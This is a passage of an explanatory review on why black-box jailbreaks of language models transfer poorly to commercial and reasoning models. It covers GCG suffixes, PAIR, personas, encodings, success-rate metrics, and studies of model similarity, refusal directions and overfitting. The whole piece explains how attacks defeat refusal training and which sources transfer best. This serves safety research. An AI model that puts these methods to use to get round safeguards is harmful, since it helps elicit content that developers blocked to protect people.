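# Why black-box jailbreaks transfer poorly to proprietary and reasoning models, and whether combining attacks helps

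## What a black-box jailbreak is and what it means for one to transfer

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. People wrote the first ones by hand, as role-play scenes and trick instructions for early chatbots. Since 2023 researchers have also written programs that search for them. A jailbreak transfers when it works on a model other than the one its author developed it on. Many do not transfer, and attacks that often succeed against small models with downloadable weights tend to do much worse against recent commercial products and models that reason at length before they answer.

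### Refusal training and how a jailbreak gets round it

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not teach it to refuse requests consistently. Developers train it to do so afterwards. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) says they usually do this with further training on judgements about which replies are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known version), together with data sets of harmful requests and the findings of people who attack the model by hand. The result is what the paper calls a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. The training does not necessarily remove the underlying knowledge, so rewording a request can sometimes still elicit it.

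Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to explain how stage magicians do their tricks. A user asks how a magician saws an assistant in half, and the chatbot declines. The user then tries a jailbreak by asking for a short story in which an old magician teaches the trick to an apprentice, and the chatbot puts the whole method into the dialogue.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the same thing formally. Let $M_a$ be the safety-trained model and $P_{harm}$ a request it would normally refuse. The attacker applies some transformation $T$ to get a new prompt, and the model replies to that:

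$$P_j = T(P_{harm}), \qquad R = M_a(P_j)$$

The attack succeeds if $\mathrm{Judge}(R, P_{harm})$ is true. The judge compares the reply with the original request, not the disguised one. In the magician case, it checks whether the story reveals the trick, regardless of how good the story is.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, the numbers that show how a small change in the input would shift the output. Models with open weights, such as Vicuna or Meta's Llama series, allow this. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read what comes back. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that this "query access" varies, since some services also return the probabilities the model gave to candidate words. In the strict sense, a black-box attacker sees only the text of the reply.

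In an adaptive black-box attack, the attacker revises the prompts in response to the target model's replies. The limit on the number of tries per request is the query budget. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the prompts before the first query to the target, usually after developing them on a source model with open weights. Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) note in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* that this lowers the barrier to attack, because the attacker doesn't need access to the commercial model while developing the prompts.

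The same attack can be white-box on one model and black-box on another, as when someone uses Vicuna's gradients to find a string of text and then pastes it into GPT-4. To account for this, contributors to *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark with a leaderboard, label each attack as white-box, black-box or "transfer".

### The main families of attack

Optimised suffixes came to wide attention with Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), leaves the harmful request as it is and appends a string of tokens, the word fragments a model reads. It then adjusts that string to minimise

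$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

where $x_{1:n}$ is the full input and $x^{*}$ is an opening of $H$ tokens in which the model agrees to help. The bet is that a model which has begun to agree will carry on. At each step gradients suggest a shortlist of single-token swaps, the program tries a batch of them, and it keeps whichever lowers the loss most. The finished suffix usually makes no sense to a human reader.

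A second approach uses another language model to write the prompts. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), in which an attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker model uses the prompt, reply and score to write a new version. PAIR needs only text from the target and often takes fewer than twenty queries, while GCG's search on an open model takes about 256,000 per request. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) extends PAIR by generating several rewrites at once and discarding the unpromising ones.

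Fixed templates and personas are the oldest family of attacks. The attacker inserts the request into a ready-made text, which typically gives the model a character to play. Personas exploit the conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Encoding attacks put the request into a cipher, a character code or a language with little training data. NIST explains these by what it calls mismatched generalisation, in which the model can understand the input but its safety training did not cover it. Multi-turn attacks start with an innocent conversation and gradually move towards the forbidden topic.

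*Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates two parts of an attack that these families mix together. The search strategy is how the attack generates and selects its prompts. The carrier is the packaging that hides the request, such as a story, a piece of code or a cipher. A persona template is nearly all carrier and involves no search. PAIR searches for prompts and can end up using many different carriers, depending on which ones get past the target.

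### Reusing a prompt and rerunning a method

"This attack transfers" can mean two quite different things, and much of the confusion in the literature starts here.

The first meaning concerns a piece of text. Cai and colleagues define it exactly. With a criterion $c$ for harmful behaviour, an original model and a new one, a prompt $p$ transfers when it succeeds on both:

$$\mathrm{Transferability}(p) \iff c(f_{orig}(p)) \wedge c(f_{new}(p))$$

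In prompt reuse, the target model receives the exact words that worked on the source model. For example, *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) evolved attacks against a single open model, then replayed the same 40 attacks unchanged on closed frontier models.

The second meaning concerns rerunning a method. An experimenter starts PAIR, or any other method, afresh on the new target, using that target's replies as feedback. The resulting prompts may have nothing in common with the ones that worked before. Fang and colleagues reran methods in this way when they ran 30 published attacks against each of ten models.

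The PAIR paper reports both measurements on the same targets, which shows the gap between them. All the reused prompts in the table below had worked on Vicuna.

| Target model | PAIR rerun on the target (share of 100 requests) | Vicuna prompts reused on the target (share of prompts that had worked on Vicuna) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 27% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 25% |
| Llama-2 | 4% | 1% |
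| Claude Instant 1.2 | 3% | 1% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% |

The transfer percentages are out of the 88 requests that PAIR broke on Vicuna, while the direct percentages are out of all 100. The 25% transfer rate for Gemini Pro is therefore about 22 requests, compared with 73 when Chao and colleagues ran PAIR on Gemini directly. On GPT-4 the figures are about 24 and 48. On GPT-3.5, reusing the prompts works almost as well as rerunning PAIR. Rerunning does better partly because it can use up to 90 queries on each request, while a reused prompt gets one try.

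Still, the Gemini row contradicts the common inference that a model that resists old prompts will also resist the method that produced them. Tests using only the old prompts would have suggested that Gemini Pro was about as resistant as GPT-4, but it was the easiest of the six models to jailbreak with the method itself. In principle, a method can work on a new model even when none of its old prompts do. On Llama-2 and Claude, the method barely worked even when guided by the target's own feedback, and an explanation of why prompts fail to transfer doesn't necessarily explain that result.

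For some attacks, only one of the two meanings applies. GCG needs gradients, so nobody outside the company can rerun it on a closed model, and only its suffixes can transfer. In the same experiments, suffixes generated on Vicuna worked 57% of the time on GPT-3.5 but 4% on GPT-4 and never on either Claude model. With a fixed template, the two meanings are the same, because rerunning the method just means pasting the next request into the same text.

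### Attack success rate, judges and benchmarks

Nearly every result in this field is an attack success rate, or ASR. The definition in *HarmBench* takes a target model $f$, an attack method $g$ that produces $N$ test prompts $x_i$ for a harmful behaviour $y$, and a classifier $c$ that returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(y, g, f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f_T(x_i), y)$$

Here $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply, cut off at $T$ tokens. This version counts prompts. Attacks that try several times per request usually come with another version, which Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out for $n$ requests and at most $K$ attempts at each:

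$$\widehat{\mathrm{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K_i : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

In this formula, $q_i$ is a request, $y_{it}$ is the target's reply on attempt $t$, $J$ is the judge, and $K_i$ is the number of attempts the attack made before it stopped. The bracket equals 1 if any attempt succeeded. So if an attack makes ten attempts at each of 100 requests and gets one harmful reply for 40 of them, its ASR is 40%, although only 4% of the replies were harmful. Making more attempts can raise the ASR without any improvement in the attack.

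Whether a jailbreak attempt counts as a success depends on the judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases (any reply containing none of them counts as a success), a classifier, a language model following written instructions, or a person. Judges sometimes disagree enough to reverse the ranking of attacks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B as the judge for *JailbreakBench* after comparing six automatic judges with the majority vote of three human experts. It agreed with the experts about as often as GPT-4 did, and its open weights let anyone repeat the scoring.

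Three sets of test requests recur in the literature. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released with their suffix attack, has 500 harmful instructions. Some are near-duplicates, so later experiments often use a reduced set of 50. HarmBench has 510 behaviours, 110 of which involve images. The HarmBench paper used the set to compare 18 attack methods across 33 models and defences. JailbreakBench has 100 behaviours in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies, plus 100 harmless requests on the same topics to catch models that refuse too much. The sets overlap because a little under half of JailbreakBench comes from earlier collections.

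Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Zou and colleagues reported a 56% success rate for GCG on Llama-2 when they optimised a suffix for each AdvBench request. The same attack on the same model scored 3% in *JailbreakBench*. *JailbreakBench* attributes its lower GCG scores mainly to harder requests and a more conservative judge.

### Reasoning models and deployed systems

A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was the first prominent example. The model can use these steps to work out the real aim of a disguised request, and a developer can train it to check the request against a policy as it reasons. But an attacker's prompt can also steer the reasoning. Many products hide the reasoning or show only a summary, so a black-box attacker often has to work from the final answer alone.

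The owner of a proprietary model keeps its weights private and sells access through a chat window or a programming interface. The model, the interface and any safeguards around them make up a deployed system. Cai and colleagues distinguish guards that screen the prompt before the model runs from guards that examine the prompt and the reply together afterwards. In their tests, a widely used guard called LlamaGuard 2 flagged 71.6% of the prompts that one automated attack had built against Llama-3-70B when given only the prompt. NIST adds measures that work over a longer span, such as logging what users do, limiting how many queries they may send and banning accounts that look malicious.

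Most source models, by contrast, run on a researcher's own machine without added filters. When a prompt that worked there fails on a commercial product, the product's model may have refused it, or the prompt may have worked on the model but been stopped by a filter. The two can look identical from outside. Deployed systems also change without notice. One popular persona template worked on 90% of the *JailbreakBench* requests with Vicuna and on none with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched that template because it was so well known. If so, the template's failure reflects that patch more than any general resistance in the models.

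### Why a failed attack is hard to read

Why do jailbreaks that succeed on a source model so often fail on proprietary and reasoning models? Does combining several methods restore the lost success, or does it only give the attacker more attempts?

When people test safeguards, a failed attack may mean that the model is robust or that the test was weak. In *JailbreakBench*, the persona template and PAIR both scored 0% on Llama-2, and GCG scored 3%. A tester with only those three results would have called the model close to unbreakable. A fourth attack, which combined a hand-tuned prompt with a random search, reached 90% on the same requests under the same judge. That attack had the advantage of using word probabilities, which a strict black-box attacker never sees. Even so, the low scores reflected the weakness of the other attacks more than the strength of the model. Chao and colleagues also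 caution that testing a defence with prompts reused from an undefended model gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve in the worst case. NIST likewise warns that evaluations may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck could find.

Public information does little to settle how hard jailbreaking is. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the safety research organisation FAR.AI, remarked that it looks very easy on social media and perhaps very hard in some companies' papers. FAR.AI's later *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks the safeguards of four leading models by what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. This cost at least reflects the attacker's effort, which a success rate alone does not.

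## The view that jailbreaks exploit flaws models share

One explanation for failed transfers assumes that models share flaws. Language models learn from much of the same text, and their developers train them to refuse in similar ways, so a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model should often work on others. On this view, a jailbreak that fails on a commercial product was probably developed on a poorly chosen source model.

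The idea comes from research on image classifiers, where a picture altered to fool one classifier often fools others. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that different classifiers learn the same fragile patterns, which help them label ordinary pictures but can change with a tiny alteration to the image. Zou and colleagues thought something similar might hold for chatbots. Their suffixes worked on products from several companies with different training methods, and they suggested that models which learn from similar sources may share some of this behaviour.

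### Suffixes from open models on commercial products

Zou and colleagues optimised some suffixes on Vicuna alone, and another on a source-model ensemble (several source models used together) that added Guanaco, a second small open model. They then attached the suffixes to 388 harmful requests and sent the resulting prompts to five commercial models from 2023.

| Target model | Request alone | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four suffixes |
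|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| PaLM-2 | 0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |
| Claude 1 (Instant) | 0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |

People usually quote the last column, which counts a request as broken if any of four suffixes worked on it. The PaLM-2 figure counts success even more loosely, because Zou and colleagues checked eight replies to each prompt, giving the attack up to 32 chances per request. But even in the single-suffix columns, one string of near-gibberish got a third or more of the requests past several models whose weights the attackers never saw.

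The differences between targets matter more for transfer. Zou and colleagues warned that the lower success rate on Claude 2 than on GPT-3.5 might not mean Claude 2 was safer, because Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which made it a rough copy of GPT-3.5. Research on image classifiers had already shown that attacks transfer much better from a copy than from an independently trained model. The proper test, they wrote, would be to build similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 and see whether the success rates went up. They also suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface was stopping some prompts before they reached the model.

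Zou and colleagues' own table offers some support for the idea that the source matters. When they added Guanaco to the source models, success on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, while success on GPT-4 fell slightly. Each figure comes from one or two suffixes, though, so some of the difference could be luck. They also tried suffixes from Llama models tuned on Claude's outputs, and these had the highest average success across a set of black-box targets. We can't tell from that average whether success rose on Claude itself, which we would expect if the copying explanation were right.

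### Measuring how alike two models are

Vicuna's history made it a plausible copy of GPT-3.5, but Zou and colleagues did not measure how similar the two models were. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) measured similarity between models and tested whether it predicts transfer. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 known jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten replies to each prompt from each model.

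A judge scored each reply from 0 (harmless or useless) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). For a request $p$, a jailbreak prompt $\tilde{p}$ built from it, and replies $r_1, \dots, r_{10}$ from model $M$, Angell and colleagues defined the prompt's strength $\mu$ and its success $\delta$ as

$$\mu(\tilde{p}, M) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{Judge}(p, r_j), \qquad \delta(\tilde{p}, M) = \max_{j}\, \mathrm{Judge}(p, r_j)$$

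If three of the ten replies score 0.9 and the other seven score 0, the strength is 0.27 and the success is 0.9. Strength reflects how reliably the prompt works, and success reflects the worst reply it drew from the model.

The similarity measure uses no harmful prompts at all. Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 ordinary instructions and recorded its internal activations, the long list of numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. Two instructions with close activations are ones that the model treats as alike. For each instruction they found the 100 nearest others and drew an arrow to each of them. The arrows together form a graph $G$ for one model and $G'$ for another, and the similarity of the two models is the share of arrows they have in common:

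$$m(G, G') = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

In a small example with four instructions, two ask for recipes and two ask for poems, and an arrow runs from each instruction to its nearest neighbour. In the first model, the two recipe instructions point to each other, and so do the two poem instructions. The second model differs only in that the arrow from the autumn poem points to the pumpkin soup recipe. The models share three of the five different arrows, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. Real pairs of models rarely scored above 0.5.

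This measure compares only which instructions are neighbours, so it works for models whose activations differ in size or scale. Because the instructions are harmless, the score also doesn't simply reflect whether two models refuse the same things.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect prediction.

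The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's strength on one predicted its success on the other, and no highly similar pair had a low AUROC. The trend was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. High similarity therefore seems to be enough for good transfer by this measure, but it isn't necessary, because some dissimilar pairs also had a high AUROC. This makes low similarity alone weak evidence that a jailbreak will fail.

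The AUROC is also narrower than the word "transfer" suggests, because it measures only how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts whether it works on the target. If only 50 of the 10,329 prompts work on the target, and they are also the 50 strongest on the source, the AUROC is a perfect 1, even though the target resists more than 99% of the prompts. "No highly similar pair transferred badly" therefore means that similar models tend to be weak to the same prompts, not that most jailbreaks carry over between them.

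### What happened when the similarity went up

Shared training could explain such a correlation. Two Llama models, for example, come from the same company, which built them from much the same data and probably gave them much the same safety training. This could produce both similar activations and shared weaknesses, without one causing the other.

Angell and colleagues tested this by making source models more similar to their targets, using only the targets' answers to harmless requests. They did this for three pairs of models, each pairing two different families. Similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42 with Qwen-2.5 14B as the source and Gemma-2 27B as the target, and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two pairs. Jailbreaks that were strong on the source then did better on the target in all three pairs, at every cut-off for what counted as strong. This held for both the existing set of prompts and new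 suffixes optimised on the altered source models.

The result is the best evidence for the shared-flaw view, since the jailbreaks transferred better even though the source models learned nothing about how their targets respond to harmful requests. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the type of attack. The existing prompts had an average success score on the target of about 0.5 or higher in all three pairs even before the source models were made more similar to their targets. The optimised suffixes transferred better after that change, but their average score stayed below roughly 0.25 in one pair and 0.15 in another.

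It is also uncertain whether similarity caused the jailbreaks to transfer. Measured similarity jumped early in the process and then levelled off, but the transfer scores did not follow the same pattern. Angell and colleagues attribute this to measuring similarity at a single layer of the network, when success depends on the whole model. The mismatch may also come from how they selected prompts. They counted only prompts that were strong on the current version of the source model, so the set they tested could change as the model did.

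Angell and colleagues think jailbreaks exploit the way models represent text in general, not just gaps that safety training missed. They connect this to the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a proposal by Huh and colleagues (2024) that models with different data and designs are converging on the same internal representation of the world. If that is right, jailbreaks should transfer more easily as models improve, and more refusal training cannot fully solve the problem. Angell and colleagues therefore recommend filters outside the model.

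### The refusal direction

The similarity score treats a model as a whole and leaves open what a successful jailbreak changes inside it. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked at this for GCG suffixes. They built on a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. To find this refusal direction, average the activations $a$ over a set of $n$ harmful prompts, do the same for $m$ harmless prompts, and subtract:

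$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^{\text{harmful}} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j^{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding $v$ to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests. Subtracting it makes the model refuse harmful ones less often.

Ball and colleagues used the refusal direction to define three quantities. Here $a$ denotes the activations on a harmful request alone, and $a'$ the activations once the suffix is added.

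- **Refusal connectivity** is $\langle a, v \rangle$, the extent to which the bare request already points in the refusal direction.
- **Suffix push** is $\langle a, v \rangle - \langle a', v \rangle$, the distance by which the suffix moves the activations back against that direction.
- **Orthogonal shift** is the size of the change from $a$ to $a'$ in all other directions.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the refusal direction points east with length 1. Without a suffix, a request sits 5 steps east and 2 north of the origin, so its refusal connectivity is 5. A suffix moves it to 1 step east and 5 north, so the suffix push is 4 steps west and the orthogonal shift is 3 steps north.

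Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of the 100 requests in *JailbreakBench* for four small open models (Qwen-2.5 3B, Llama-3.2 1B, Vicuna 13B and Llama-2 7B), which produced 10,000 suffixes per model. They then tried each suffix on the 99 requests it was not optimised for, giving 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model.

Suffix push was the best predictor overall. In a regression that included all three quantities, one standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2 and by about 37 on Llama-2, with the other two quantities at their averages. Requests with high refusal connectivity were harder to jailbreak on three of the models, and on Vicuna this mattered more than the push. The orthogonal shift had a smaller effect, raising the odds on two models and lowering them on the other two. Whether a suffix for one request worked on another depended little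 on how similar the requests were in meaning. Some suffixes failed on the request they were optimised for but worked on others.

They also used this result to modify GCG so that it favoured suffixes with more push, which raised its success rate on Llama-3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% at best. The gain is small in absolute terms, but it is in the direction the regression predicts, so the push seems to be more than a by-product of success.

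Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, reached a compatible conclusion. They made 1,200 suffixes for Google's Gemma-2 2B, each for a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20 to 60%. They traced the effect to the last few tokens before the reply begins, where the model gathers what it has read so far. A successful suffix dominates this step, so the harmful request contributes almost nothing. Suffixes that did this more strongly tended to work on more requests (correlation 0.55). When the researchers dampened this effect inside the model, the success rate of a test set of suffixes fell from 60% to 9% on Gemma-2, 16% on a Qwen model and 24% on a Llama model, with little loss of general ability.

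The same defence worked on models from three companies, so this weakness seems to be common. But both groups mostly studied whether a suffix transfers between requests within the same model, not whether it transfers to another model. Each model has its own refusal direction. A suffix that pushes strongly against Vicuna's may have no effect on Claude's, even if both models refuse by the same mechanism and a different suffix would jailbreak Claude.

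Ball and colleagues tested one pair of models, Llama-3.2 and Qwen, in both directions. When suffixes were transferred from Llama-3.2 to Qwen, the three quantities predicted success in much the same way as they did within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama-3.2, the researchers found no significant effects, probably because so few suffixes worked.

### Strong and weak source models

Llama-3.2 is more strongly aligned than Qwen, meaning that its safety training makes it harder to jailbreak, and its suffixes worked on Qwen much better than Qwen's worked on Llama-3.2. This suggests that attacks transfer better when they are developed on the harder model. Researchers have often developed theirs on Vicuna instead, which Ball and colleagues chose as an example of an easy model. There is no particular reason to expect a suffix that barely works on Vicuna to work on a harder model.

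Results from two public competitions, in which contestants attacked AI agents (models that can use tools and act for a user), showed related patterns on a larger scale. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), most successful attacks were specific to one model and one kind of misbehaviour, but a significant minority worked on several models with minimal changes. A model's capability had no strong link to how often attacks transferred to it.

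*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a contest in indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page. The 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks that had worked on the most robust models also worked on others 44 to 81% of the time, while attacks from vulnerable models rarely worked on more robust ones. This pattern matches what Ball and colleagues found, but the percentages don't apply to jailbreaks, because a user asking for forbidden help is a different problem.

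These results support the "wrong source" argument less than they seem to, because the targets also differed in how easy they were to attack. Qwen was the easiest of Ball's four models to attack with its own suffixes, so almost any suffix had a better chance there than on Llama-3.2. Likewise, every other model in the contest was easier to attack than the most robust ones. An attack could transfer well from a robust model to a vulnerable one simply because the target is vulnerable. Isolating the effect of the source would require comparing attacks from several sources on the same target. The organisers of the 2026 contest also thought that robust and vulnerable models may fail in qualitatively different ways, which doesn't fit easily with the idea that all models share one set of flaws.

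Transfer is also less practical if it works well only from a source model about as robust as the target, because the attacker must first break a robust model, which transfer was supposed to avoid. Some small models are hard to break, such as Llama-3.2 with only a billion parameters. But an attacker targeting the best-defended commercial systems may have no open model that is nearly as robust.

### Prompts that carried over in 2026

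In the clearest recent case, a jailbreak written for one model also worked on its successor. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for FAR.AI. The model refused every harmful request they made directly. They then tried, unchanged, a jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for the older DeepSeek-V3.2. It succeeded 100% of the time on requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

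Struppek and colleagues name both models and ran the test through DeepSeek's official interface. But they do not state how many requests they used or how they judged the replies, so we can't tell how large the test behind the 100% was. A stricter judge would probably not change the finding that the old prompt still worked, because the failure was so complete.

The finding is less clear as evidence of shared flaws. A model and its direct successor are about the most favourable pair for transfer, because they probably share much of their data and training methods. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any updates to the safeguards had failed to fix a publicly known weakness. That alone may explain the result. If DeepSeek's developers never trained the new model against the old prompt, the prompt's success reflects how they handled known jailbreaks more than any deep similarity between models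 from different companies.

A broader claim appears in the description of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*. It mentions jailbreaks from small open models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no model names, dates or success rates. The guest, Matt Fredrikson, co-wrote the 2023 suffix paper, so he may have been retelling that result. The claim shouldn't count as evidence about 2026 systems.

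### Applying the view to closed models

All 20 models that Angell and colleagues compared have open weights, and so do those that Ball and Ben-Tov studied. Computing the similarity score or the refusal direction requires a model's internal activations, so an outsider cannot measure how similar Vicuna or Qwen is to a current Claude or GPT model, or how far a suffix pushes such a model away from refusal.

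This makes the view hard to test on the models that matter most here. Without a separate measurement of similarity, one can explain a successful transfer to a closed model by saying the source was similar, and a failed one by saying it was not similar enough. Even among open models, similarity explains success better than failure, because some dissimilar pairs transferred well. A filter can also stop a prompt no matter how similar the two models are.

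Even if leading models share flaws, attackers can't necessarily exploit them in every system. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four leading systems. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack that FAR.AI ran, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were jailbroken under identical conditions. The estimated cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold between the most and least secure systems. The underlying models could still have weaknesses in common, with better filters or more thorough safety training protecting some of them.

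The comparison that Zou and colleagues proposed in 2023 would be a fairer test of the view. It would measure whether jailbreaks work better on a particular closed model when they come from a source model that closely resembles it than from one that doesn't. Angell and colleagues ran a version of this experiment, and jailbreaks from the more similar source worked better, but their targets were open models with no filters in front of them.

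## The view that attacks overfit the model they were made on

A model overfits when it learns accidental details of its training examples and then does badly on new ones. A jailbreak can similarly overfit the model it was made on. GCG favours changes that lower the source model's loss, whether they exploit a weakness that many models share or a quirk of that model. On this view, a suffix fails on a new model because the search tuned it too closely to the source model.

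### Thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested GCG suffixes on 13 open models. They used three sets of source models from the 2023 suffix paper by Zou and colleagues, all built from Vicuna and Guanaco, and made three suffixes with each set. Some models answer harmful requests without any jailbreak, so Meade and colleagues counted only the improvement that a suffix brought:

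$$\Delta\mathrm{ASR} = \max(0,\ \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{with suffix}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{without suffix}})$$

If a model complies with 10 of 25 bare requests and with 12 when the suffix is added, its ASR is 48% but its ΔASR is 8 percentage points.

Some suffixes worked on MPT-7B, Koala-7B and the smaller Guanaco. On six other models (two each from the Llama-2, Gemma and Starling families), the average gain was close to zero for all three source sets. The developers of those six used preference optimisation (training on judgements about which replies are better). The other models had mostly learned to refuse by imitating example conversations, which Meade and colleagues call alignment by fine-tuning. Two other attack methods, BEAST and AutoDAN, also transferred inconsistently and did worst on the preference-optimised models.

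These results are consistent with the 2023 paper. When Meade and colleagues repeated part of its experiment with the original scoring, they got similar numbers on the models that Zou and colleagues had tested. They attribute their different conclusion to their wider range of target models.

Overfitting is a less certain explanation for the failures, because the six resistant models were also hard to attack directly. Suffixes optimised on Llama-2 13B raised the attack success rate on that model by only 4 points on average. Of three suffixes optimised on the 7B and 13B versions together, two got no harmful replies from either model. We can learn little about transfer from a suffix that fails on the model it was optimised on. After 100 steps of direct optimisation, the success rate had not changed on Llama-2 7B or one of the Starling models, but it had risen by at least 40 points on most of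 the fine-tuned models. Much of the gap between the two groups therefore seems to be a difference in robustness.

Preference optimisation may not be the cause of that robustness either. OpenChat-3.5, which was trained without it, also resisted transferred suffixes. In their only controlled comparison of the two kinds of training, Meade and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the same data, one with preference optimisation and one with fine-tuning, and GCG broke both equally fast. They suspect that the model was too small or the training data insufficient to show a difference.

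They also fine-tuned a Llama-2 base model on the replies of Llama-2 7B Chat. This copy refused harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-optimised models, but GCG broke it within a few steps. A copy can evidently learn what the original refuses without acquiring its resistance to attack, so the copies of GPT-4 and Claude that Zou and colleagues proposed using as sources might be poorer stand-ins than they look.

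Overfitting may still explain part of the failure on Llama-2. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) attacked Llama-2 7B directly with a search method called RAILS, which used the model's word probabilities and up to 20 prompts per request. It succeeded on 90% of requests. This shows that suffixes can break Llama-2, although the ones that Meade and colleagues transferred from Vicuna did not.

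### Where the model's attention goes

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for overfitting. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) studied which words a model relies on to judge a request's intent. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the intent, then removed the request's words one at a time and recorded how much the prediction changed. Each word's share of the total change is its "perceived importance". Their example was a short request about building a bomb, with Llama-2 7B Chat as the source model and Llama-2 13B Chat as the target.

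| Part of the prompt | Share on the source | Share on the target |
|---|---|---|
| "Build" and "bomb", request alone | 58% | 58% |
| "Build" and "bomb", GCG suffix added | 15% | 26% |
| The GCG suffix | 63% | 35% |
| The text that PAIR put around the request | 67% | 43% |

The suffix takes most of the importance away from the request on the source model, but it loses nearly half of its share of importance on the target model. PAIR's text also loses a good deal. Lin and colleagues argue that the target model can therefore focus on the harmful words again and refuse.

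They then swapped the two halves of the suffix and retested it on the source model, where its share fell from 63% to 40%. They conclude that the suffix depends on a delicate interaction between its tokens, and that the search has fitted this interaction to the source model's parameters.

The first half of this account fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' finding that strong suffixes crowd out the harmful request inside Gemma-2. The second half has less support. All the shares come from a single request, and even on the target, "build" and "bomb" have 14% and 12% with the suffix present, about the same as neutral words like "how" and "to", so the harmful words don't stand out there either. The swap test shows only that word order matters. An ordinary English paragraph would probably lose some of its effect on any reader if someone swapped its halves.

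### The demand for one exact reply

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, attribute poor transfer to GCG's requirement that the reply begin with one fixed phrase. Suppose a request asks how a magician saws an assistant in half, and the required opening is "Sure, here is how to saw an assistant in half". A reply that begins "To saw an assistant in half, first..." reveals the trick just as fully, but GCG scores it as worse.

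Let $F_A$ be the set of all prompts that jailbreak model $A$, and $F_B$ the same for model $B$. The prompts that transfer are those in the overlap, $F_A \cap F_B$. A search on $A$ covers only part of $F_A$, and the demand for an exact reply shrinks that part further, towards prompts that suit $A$'s own habits. Yang and colleagues split GCG's loss into three parts:

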